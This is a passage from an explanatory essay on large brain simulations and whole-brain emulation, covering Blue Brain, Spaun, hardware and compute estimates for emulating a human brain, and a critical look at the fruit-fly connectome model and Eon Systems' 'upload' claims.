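Some of the methods that make these networks so large also make it harder for them to learn. CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating synapses from a formula when it needs them, much as Izhikevich's program did. Recomputing a synapse from a fixed formula loses any changes made by learning, unless the program stores them separately, which uses up some of the memory it saved. Fudan University's simulation does not store individual synapses either, according to Golosio and colleagues.

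### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 as a partnership between IBM and his institution, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. IBM wanted to show off its Blue Gene supercomputer. In 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would one day talk back to him and search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio".

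The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought that Markram's attack on IBM also cast doubt on Markram's own work. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he pointed out that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, so nobody could tell whether it was making progress. Seung gave Markram credit for his realistic neurons, each made of hundreds of electrical compartments, but there was no connectome of the cortex to show how to connect them. Blue Brain assumed that wherever two neurons' fibres touched, they formed a synapse with a certain probability, and researchers had already found exceptions to this rule.

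Markram's promise still attracted money. In 2013 the European Commission began funding the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme under his leadership with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known goal was to simulate a whole human brain.

In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission threatening to boycott the project, and several hundred more signed later. The project's leaders had just dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from the core programme. The signatories thought this further narrowed a project that was already too narrow, and they also criticised its management. Many neuroscientists also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain when so little was known about how its parts work.

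A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre, agreed with much of the criticism. It reported in 2015 that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and that the project had lost scientific credibility as a result. Markram and the two other members of the executive board gave up control. The project then concentrated on tools for other researchers, such as brain atlases, shared data and simulation software, which it later combined on a platform called EBRAINS. It also paid for much of the development of SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS.

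The project cost about €600 million and ended in September 2023. The Commission counts EBRAINS as the project's main legacy. *Nature*'s retrospective that year credited the project's scientists with detailed maps of at least 200 brain regions and with work on brain implants to treat blindness, but noted that they had not simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told the journal that the project's output had become "fragmented and mosaic-like".

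Blue Brain continued on Swiss funding until the end of 2024, five years after Markram missed his 2019 deadline for modeling a whole human brain. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a reconstruction of a tiny piece of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model reproduced several kinds of activity that experimenters had recorded in living tissue, which makes it useful for research.

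Modha also made a forecast for 2019, but about hardware. He wrote that a supercomputer with a speed of one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) and four petabytes of memory might then run a human-scale simulation in nearly real time. Such machines arrived a few years late, and human-scale simulations soon followed, though they ran much slower than real time. It was much easier to forecast the size of simulations than what they would be able to do.

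### Spaun

In November 2012, the same month IBM reported its 530-billion-neuron run, Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo published a model called Spaun in *Science*. Spaun had about 2.5 million spiking neurons, roughly 200,000 times fewer than IBM's network, and could perform eight tasks.

Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels and writes its answers with a simulated arm. A symbol at the start indicates which task to perform. Spaun can recognise a handwritten digit, copy one in the original handwriting, repeat a list from memory, count, and answer questions about the order of a list. It can learn by trial and error which of several gambles brings the most reward. It can also complete patterns like those in intelligence tests, and it scored about as well on these as an average person.

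The model can do all this because its designers gave each group of neurons a job. In Spaun a concept is a long list of numbers, or vector, which a group of neurons represents by its pattern of firing. To remember the list "3, 7", the model computes:

memory = (FIRST ⊛ THREE) + (SECOND ⊛ SEVEN)

The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution, an operation that binds two vectors into a new one of the same length. The model retrieves the first digit by binding the memory to the inverse of FIRST. This gives THREE plus some noise, and another group of neurons selects the closest known concept. The noise grows with the length of the list, so Spaun makes more mistakes on long lists. Its recall, like people's, is most accurate for the first and last items.

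Eliasmith's team designed this scheme themselves instead of having the network learn it. They decided what each group of neurons should represent and compute, then calculated the connection strengths needed to produce that behavior. The groups correspond loosely to regions of a real brain. One set imitates the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and routes information between the other parts.

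Spaun's advantage over the larger networks was its organisation, not its speed, since it needed more than two hours of computing to simulate one second. Though tiny, it did several things fairly well, whereas a network can have far more neurons than a human brain and do nothing useful.

Spaun and IBM's network differ in almost everything, so comparing them cannot show that size is unimportant. A Spaun with more neurons could probably store its vectors more precisely and represent more concepts. Spaun's designers had to decide how to organise it. Apart from the gambling task, it learned little while it ran, and it could not have learned a ninth task on its own. Designing a general intelligence this way would raise the same problem Hugo de Garis faced with his 65,000 modules, because somebody would have to decide what every part should do.

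### Darwin Monkey's reasoning and mathematics

Zhejiang University reports that the DeepSeek language model, running on the brain-scale machine Darwin Monkey, reasons logically, generates content and solves mathematical problems. Darwin Monkey therefore seems at first to be an exception among brain-scale machines, because it can do something intelligent.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trains its models on graphics processors, using gradient descent and enormous amounts of text. It has also given models mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded them for correct answers. This training produces a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the numbers to another suitable machine copies the ability as well.

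Darwin Monkey's ability to solve mathematical problems comes from the connection strengths in the model it runs. If the Zhejiang team ran the same model on graphics processors, it would still solve the problems. If they replaced its connection strengths with random ones, it would solve none of them, even with the same number of neurons. A living macaque has plenty of neurons and excellent wiring, but it cannot solve written mathematical problems because nobody has taught it to read. The machine's likeness to a macaque therefore can't explain its mathematical ability.

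The model's size is also uncertain because the announcement doesn't specify the version. It doesn't give any test scores either. DeepSeek's largest model when Darwin Monkey appeared had 671 billion connection strengths, while the machine has room for only about 100 billion synapses. If each connection strength needed its own synapse, the model would take up almost seven Darwin Monkeys. The team probably compressed a larger model or used one of DeepSeek's smaller versions, which had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion connection strengths and would fit more easily.

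Running a large language model on neuromorphic chips would still be a considerable engineering achievement. It would be more relevant to AGI if the model had learned something important on the machine. Zhejiang University says the chips support real-time online learning, but it does not say this feature produced the reasoning or the mathematics.

### How many synapses a macaque's neurons have

The comparison with a macaque is weak even on neuron count alone. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted a rhesus macaque's neurons by dissolving its brain into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found about 6.4 billion neurons, including about 1.7 billion in the cerebral cortex. Darwin Monkey has "over two billion" neurons, which is enough to match the macaque's cortex but only about a third of the number in its whole brain.

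The difference in connections is much larger. Based on their announced totals, Darwin Monkey can have only 45 to 50 synapses per neuron on average, and Hala Point about 111. Golosio and colleagues say a neuron in the human cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000, and their model of macaque vision has about 5,900 per neuron.

Darwin Monkey has room for about 500 times as many neurons as that model contains, but only about four times as many synapses. At 5,900 synapses per neuron, it would run out of synapses after 17 million neurons, leaving the rest unconnected.

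This comparison slightly understates how many neurons Darwin Monkey could connect, because cortical neurons have unusually many synapses. Most of a mammal's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that receive only a handful of inputs each, which lowers the average for the whole brain. Even with about 1,200 synapses per neuron, as in the human-scale model by Feng and colleagues, Darwin Monkey could connect about 86 million neurons, slightly more than a mouse has.

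A machine with few synapses per neuron can still be useful, because engineers can choose a ratio to suit the task and a chip can use each synapse far more often than a brain does. But if Modha was right to measure scale in synapses, these machines are much further in scale from the animals named in their publicity than their neuron counts suggest.

### Scale combined with learning

A defender of the scale premise can fairly object that almost none of this evidence tests it. The premise is that ability grows with scale given suitable architecture and learning, and most of the large networks had random or statistical wiring and no training. IBM's cat-scale network had synapses that could learn, but it had no body and little to learn from. A newborn animal's brain would also fail most tests, but this doesn't show that brains are unimportant to ability.

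This is a strong reply, and evidence from conventional AI supports part of it. Language models have generally become more capable as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. But making a model larger helps only if its training increases too. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion connection strengths, and it outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. They used about the same amount of computing for both but trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

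The evidence on how size affects language models doesn't automatically apply to brain-scale hardware. Developers got that evidence by training models of many sizes with the same algorithm and measuring the results. To test fairly whether ability grows with the number of neurons, researchers would have to do the same with spiking networks. They would pick a brain-like learning rule, give networks of, say, one million, ten million and a hundred million neurons the same experience, and see whether the larger ones learned more. If ability rose steadily with size, a machine with billions of neurons would be an obvious next step. If it levelled off early, adding neurons would help little until somebody found a better learning rule.

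Such a test would have been impractical on most of the machines that ran the large simulations, because learning takes time and they ran much slower than a brain. At the speed of IBM's 2012 run, one day of experience would have taken more than four years. Fudan University's simulation is much faster, but a ten-year childhood would still take 1,200 years. Neuromorphic machines are faster still. SpiNNaker2 runs at the speed of a living brain, and Intel says that Hala Point can run its full 1.15 billion neurons about 20 times faster than that, which would fit ten years of experience into six months.

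But anyone who replies that the large simulations failed because they lacked learning concedes that neuron count alone predicts very little. On that view, a simulation of two billion neurons, or ten billion, is almost no evidence of progress towards AGI unless it comes with a learning rule that works better in larger networks. The field has no agreed way to check for this yet. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain emulation still lacked standard criteria for judging its models, and they proposed testing the models on behaviour and responses to interference as well as on activity.

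## How much computing a human brain would need

The computing power needed to run a human brain depends mainly on how much of each neuron the model includes. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a computer performs each second. The highest estimate is ten thousand trillion times the lowest.

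### The cost of one neuron

In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich, who completed his human-sized simulation the following year, counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity in various models. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 operations. Izhikevich's own model takes 13 and has a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, which lets it fire in bursts and other patterns that the simpler neuron can't produce. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions across the membrane, takes 1,200. *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011) reproduces his results.

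The counts also depend on how accurately a program solves the equations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond to simulate. For Izhikevich's model, they estimate 10 to 40 with coarse time steps but hundreds or thousands with fine ones, so it may need almost as many operations as the Hodgkin–Huxley model when spike times have to be accurate.

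The computation needed to simulate a neuron grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments it is divided into, so five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments take about 6,000 operations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, though a highly detailed neuron could need hundreds. They rule out simulating individual atoms because such simulations cover a few microseconds at most.

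For 86 billion neurons, Izhikevich's operation counts come to about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with integrate-and-fire neurons, 10¹⁵ with his own model and 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Dividing each Hodgkin–Huxley neuron into five compartments would raise the last figure to about 5 × 10¹⁷. These figures exclude synapses, which usually account for most of the computation.

### The cost of the synapses

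A neuron might have 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second. A program that updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond performs 100 million updates a second for this one neuron. An event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, performs 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses reduce the computing needed for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, even if the neurons are still updated at fixed intervals.

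Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that event-driven simulation would be about as slow as clocked simulation, but they were counting updates to neurons. The neuron in this example receives 10,000 spikes a second, so recalculating its voltage at every spike would take as many updates as recalculating it every tenth of a millisecond. Both conclusions can be right, because the saving comes from the synapses rather than the neurons.

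A common estimate of the computing a brain needs multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the average firing rate. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes a second, which gives 10⁹ FLOP/s for a fruit fly and 10¹⁰ for a honeybee. The same assumptions give nearly 10¹⁵ for a person. This counts one operation per spike at each synapse and almost nothing for the neuron itself. According to the paper, models this simple are almost certainly not realistic enough.

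### Scaling up from a mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues combine neurons and synapses in an estimate for the mouse. At the low end they assume leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. At the high end each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. A mouse neuron then needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. This is too little computing to update every synapse at every step, so the estimate presumably assumes event-driven synapses. Applied to a human brain, it gives:

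86 billion × 0.3 million FLOP/s ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

86 billion × 4 million FLOP/s ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

86 billion × 15 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 petabytes

86 billion × 30 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 petabytes

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of them just to hold the model's 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. It would take about 16,000 to 32,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that usually has 80 gigabytes. Other estimates are similar. Schons expects a human simulation with the simplest neurons to need about 20,000 GPUs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

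The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats human neurons like mouse neurons. Human neurons may have more synapses, or longer branches that need more compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom cite figures in which a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human. This is close to its share of the neurons, which suggests that the two species have similar average numbers of synapses per neuron. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to obtain, and that the memory needed is very sensitive to them. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per synapse, half to record what it connects and half for its current state. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, a human brain would need about 7 petabytes, or the memory of 24,000 of the largest GPUs.

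The mouse models also omit glia, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once) and long-term plasticity. Without long-term plasticity, a copied brain could not form new memories, so it would lack the learning ability that general intelligence requires. Adding it would take more computing, but how much more depends on learning rules that nobody has yet determined.

Real simulations have needed far more computing than such counts suggest. In 2006 researchers simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. The machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time would have required about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, about 400 times what Izhikevich's count gives for six compartments. The synapses explain part of the gap, and the time that processors spend waiting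 for data probably explains another part. Sandberg and Bostrom give a much lower figure for this simulation, 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is close to the mouse estimate, because they divide the machine's speed by the number of neurons without adjusting for the slowdown.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a human brain at successive levels of detail. According to AI Impacts, the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible require 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The lowest level models the brain as a network of spiking neurons. The middle level divides it into 10¹⁵ compartments, each requiring 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, which gives 10²² FLOP/s. The highest level has ten times as many compartments and also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each. Modeling individual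 molecules would require 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which no foreseeable computer will provide.

Sandberg and Bostrom called these numbers debatable. The inputs they list for the spiking network multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the published figure, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the figure for the next level is a thousand times higher still.

They also forecast when hardware would reach each level. If supercomputer prices kept falling at their recent rate, a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by about 2008. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, it would take until about 2023. The slower forecast was nearly right. El Capitan, an American supercomputer launched in 2024, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million.

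### Matching what a brain can do

A machine may be able to do what a brain does without copying how the brain does it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. A program that recognised faces as well as a person would meet this standard for that task. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

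Carlsmith relies most on estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One way to get this range is to assume 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second across all synapses, and each might take 1 to 100 operations to model.

He gives less weight to another method, which starts with a part of the brain whose function engineers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up from there. The retina may not be typical, and nobody is sure how much computing it takes to replace one fully.

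Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

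This limit falls below two of the three levels that the Oxford workshop favoured. Both can be right, because a detailed emulation has to calculate the brain's chemistry at every step, including where the ions will go, and a brain doesn't. Carlsmith's low figures are therefore encouraging for people who want a machine with human abilities, but they don't reduce the computing needed to copy a particular person.

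The 10¹⁵ estimate has two caveats. Carlsmith says the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication it needs, which is often untrue for brain models.

### How current machines compare

The table compares the estimates with El Capitan and Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI built in 2024. AI companies have since built larger clusters.

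| Estimate or machine | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task performance (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | – |
| Mouse estimate scaled to a human | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Spiking network (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| Compartments with ion channels (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 10 |
| Compartments with chemistry (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
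| El Capitan | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 |
| Colossus, as first built | 10²⁰ | 8 |

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a single chip may do enough arithmetic to match a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. Colossus could in theory do the arithmetic for at least 290 copies of the scaled-up mouse model, but its memory would hold only three to six.

Speed is a bigger limit than memory for emulations at least as detailed as compartments with ion channels. El Capitan has about half the memory that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would be needed at that level, but less than a five-thousandth of the speed. They expected storage to be manageable and processing to be the more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they consider simpler models, and because processors have improved much faster than memory since 2008.

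### Memory and links between chips

Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall. Over the past few decades, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled about every two years, while the rate at which it can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, this compounds to a 59,000-fold increase in arithmetic speed, 110-fold in memory speed and 29-fold in link capacity.

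Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, had about 0.25 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s, while El Capitan has about 0.003. The scaled-up mouse model needs between 0.0075 and 0.05, so the Earth Simulator had a better amount of memory relative to its speed for simulating brains.

Reading memory fast enough is often a bigger problem than having enough of it. A Blackwell Ultra can read about 8 terabytes a second, so reading its whole memory takes 36 milliseconds. If that memory were full of synapses and the chip had to update all of them every tenth of a millisecond, it would run at least 360 times slower than a brain, however fast its arithmetic was. With event-driven synapses and one spike a second per neuron, only about one synapse in 10,000 needs updating at each step. But those synapses are scattered around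 the memory, and the chip reaches its full read speed only on long continuous blocks.

Links between chips cause a similar problem. Suppose a machine has 9,000 chips, and a neuron has 5,000 outgoing synapses whose targets are spread across them at random. Each time the neuron fires, the machine has to send a message to nearly 4,000 chips, preferably before the next step begins. Most connections in a real brain are short, so programmers can reduce this traffic by putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip. They can also combine all the spikes bound for one chip into a single message. Even so, Fudan University's human-scale simulation ran far slower than real time.

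In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) suggests that computing may be less of a challenge than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, but he too regards connectivity as a significant difficulty. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* bases its estimate on communication. It compares how many connections brains and computers can follow each second, then converts the result to arithmetic using the ratio between the two in a few existing computers. This gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the scaled-up mouse estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

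### Whether neuromorphic designs help

Neuromorphic chips address both problems by placing memory beside the processors and sending messages only when neurons fire. *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, an early sketch from the University of Manchester, which built SpiNNaker, estimated that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁷ instructions a second. The researchers hoped that building the neural algorithms directly into hardware would reduce this requirement by several orders of magnitude.

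A neuromorphic design keeps all the memory beside the processing, which makes the data easier to reach but enough of it harder to store. Intel's Hala Point has room for 128 billion synapses, so a brain with 100 trillion would need about 780 of these machines, or 900,000 Loihi 2 chips. A Loihi 2 is much smaller than a GPU, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but they show how much hardware the design needs. Spikes would also still have to travel between 780 cabinets.

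The benefit also depends on the model. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously, which makes them hard to run on an event-driven system. In a densely connected network with a high firing rate, tracking events can offset much of the saving from skipping inactive parts. Some GPU software can also process synapses only when spikes arrive, though Zanichelli and colleagues say this is still far from common. Neuromorphic hardware may well reduce the computation needed for a simple human-scale model, but the model would still need petabytes of memory.

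### What enough hardware would leave undone

Training a network and copying a brain both require a powerful enough computer, but having that computer doesn't provide a learning rule, a wiring diagram or the right settings for the neurons.

Training a network on twenty years of experience at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, which Colossus could perform in under two hours at its full theoretical speed. Training would take longer in practice because some experiences have to come before others. But if anyone had a learning rule as good as the brain's, computing power would hardly be an obstacle. With existing methods, training a network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

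Zanichelli and colleagues leave the computing needed to find the settings of a copied brain's neurons and synapses out of their estimates because it varies too much to predict. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their work, names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The clearest example is the roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons. Schons calculates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet there is still no accurate working model of the worm.

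## Whether a wiring map is enough to reproduce behaviour

The argument for copying a brain assumes that a map of its connections, together with some recordings, contains enough information to reproduce the animal's behaviour. Researchers can test this assumption on small animals long before anyone maps a human brain. The fruit fly has provided the best evidence for it and the most disputed claim about it, but researchers have tested it longest on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

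### Forty years with the worm's connectome

The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers in Cambridge published the first map of their connections in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten worm connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development. If a wiring map were enough to reproduce behaviour, the worm should have been the first animal anyone emulated.

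Some models now behave a little like worms. In 2024 a Chinese team joined a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment, and the simulated worm moved towards an attractive target in zigzags, as real worms do. The team built the model using recordings of neural activity as well as the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the behaviours that such models reproduce as basic. A living worm also learns from experience and behaves differently when hungry, and most models leave out the chemistry behind this. Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain simulations of several species from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation.

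The worm's wiring map shows where the synapses are but not whether each one excites or inhibits its target. The modeller also has to guess how each cell responds to its inputs, because most of the worm's neurons produce continuously varying signals rather than spikes. When researchers measured how activity spreads through living worms, the anatomical connections alone did not predict it well. Some signals evidently travel outside the synapses, as chemicals that drift between cells.

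### How the fruit-fly model works

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a simpler model of its brain has done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from FlyWire, a map of an adult fly's brain with about 50 million synapses. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The resting voltage, the threshold and the time constants came from earlier work on flies. The strength of the connection between two neurons came from the map:

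w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depends on which neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases. A machine-learning program had predicted the transmitter at each synapse from the microscope images, and the researchers gave each neuron a single sign based on what most of its synapses seemed to release. Acetylcholine counts as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate count as inhibitory. About 7 percent of the neurons release dopamine, serotonin or a related chemical, and the model treats these as ordinary excitatory cells, which is a crude approximation.

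The 0.275 millivolts is the only number the team tuned. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through.

Suppose one neuron connects to another through 100 excitatory synapses. A spike adds 27.5 millivolts to the receiving cell's input, but the cell's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, because the input fades within a few milliseconds and the voltage responds more slowly. The cell fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, so one such spike is not enough, but two at the same moment would be.

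Every neuron is silent at the start of a simulation. The researchers made chosen sensory neurons fire at random moments at a set average rate, simulated one second of brain activity, and recorded which other neurons fired. They repeated this 30 times. When they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 200 spikes a second, 455 neurons responded, including MN9. They then activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons on its own to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced each in turn while the sugar-sensing neurons fired to see which ones MN9 depended on.

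Many of the predictions held when the researchers used light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies. For example, earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt, but the model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong.

A test on grooming is more informative, because counting synapses alone would have given the wrong answer. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, and imaging of living flies confirmed this. The second group seems to have a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, although nobody had tested that explanation in a real fly.

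As a control, the researchers also shuffled the connection strengths at random across the whole brain, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with the shuffled ones. The model's success therefore depends on which connections are strong, so having the right neurons in a network the size of a fly's brain is not enough.

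### What 95 percent accuracy means

Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, made the model famous in March 2026. Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in a newsletter post, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the 2024 model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". A reader could take this to mean that the model predicts a fly's movements correctly 95 percent of the time.

The number almost certainly comes from a much narrower test. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict whether activating each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region would make the proboscis extend. They counted any firing of MN9 in the model as a prediction that it would, then activated the same cell types with light in ten living flies per type.

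| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. But only 14 of the types extend the proboscis, so answering no every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The model's positive predictions are more impressive. It predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis and was right about 10, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included one or two correct ones. It missed the other 4 types that extend the proboscis.

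Across the broader set of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Without the 106 easy-to-guess cases, the figure falls to 84 percent, or about 49 out of 58. This is still remarkable for a model with one tuned number. The predictions cover two short circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, and mostly concern whether a neuron responds or matters at all. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

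The fly model was also given an easier test than the worm's wiring. It was tested on which neurons can drive one muscle, through a feeding reflex with relatively few steps, while the worm's wiring was tested on how activity spreads through a whole nervous system. The two results are compatible if wiring determines activity along strong, short pathways much better than it does elsewhere.

### Eon's fly and its body

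In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had used the brain model to control a simulated body. A video showed a fly walking towards pieces of banana, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree could not work out what the percentage meant. The figure matches the brain model's 91 percent accuracy on 164 predictions in 2024. If it came from there, it measures the brain model without a body.

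Two days later Eon Systems published a far more careful technical description. The company had combined existing parts: the 2024 brain model, another laboratory's model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts events in the virtual world into the firing of sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons, and moves the body. For example, sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.

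Eon compares the brain model's outputs to the controls of a car. One type of neuron sets the forward speed, two others steer, others start grooming, and MN9 signals feeding. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then determine how the legs move. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps, but Eon's model has none of them. The company chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. It also admitted that the visual activity in the video was "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

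The connectome helped to select the behaviour, and the pre-built controllers performed it. Critics thought this fell far short of an "upload". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the whole brain by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly.

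Turaga is probably right about the walking, since the controller can walk whenever it receives a forward signal. But Eon's connectome probably contributed to the feeding. The shuffled networks of 2024 almost never activated MN9 in response to sugar, so a scrambled brain would seldom have triggered eating at the right moment. A three-line script could have done the same job, however, and viewers can't tell from a video whether a script or a connectome produced the behaviour.

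Replying for Eon, Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg, also replying for Eon, argued that uploading comes in degrees. The essay counters that by this standard any model that uses anatomical wiring is a partial upload, including the 2024 model before Eon gave it a body. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on definitions and success criteria before anyone makes such claims, which would have prevented most of this argument.

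Eon seems not to have published a paper on the embodied fly. The Decoder reported that the company released code in March for the brain model, which was largely public already, but not for the link to the body. In August an academic reviewer complained that Eon's claim had still come without a paper, preprint or code repository. Without these, outsiders cannot rerun the demonstration with scrambled wiring.

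### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

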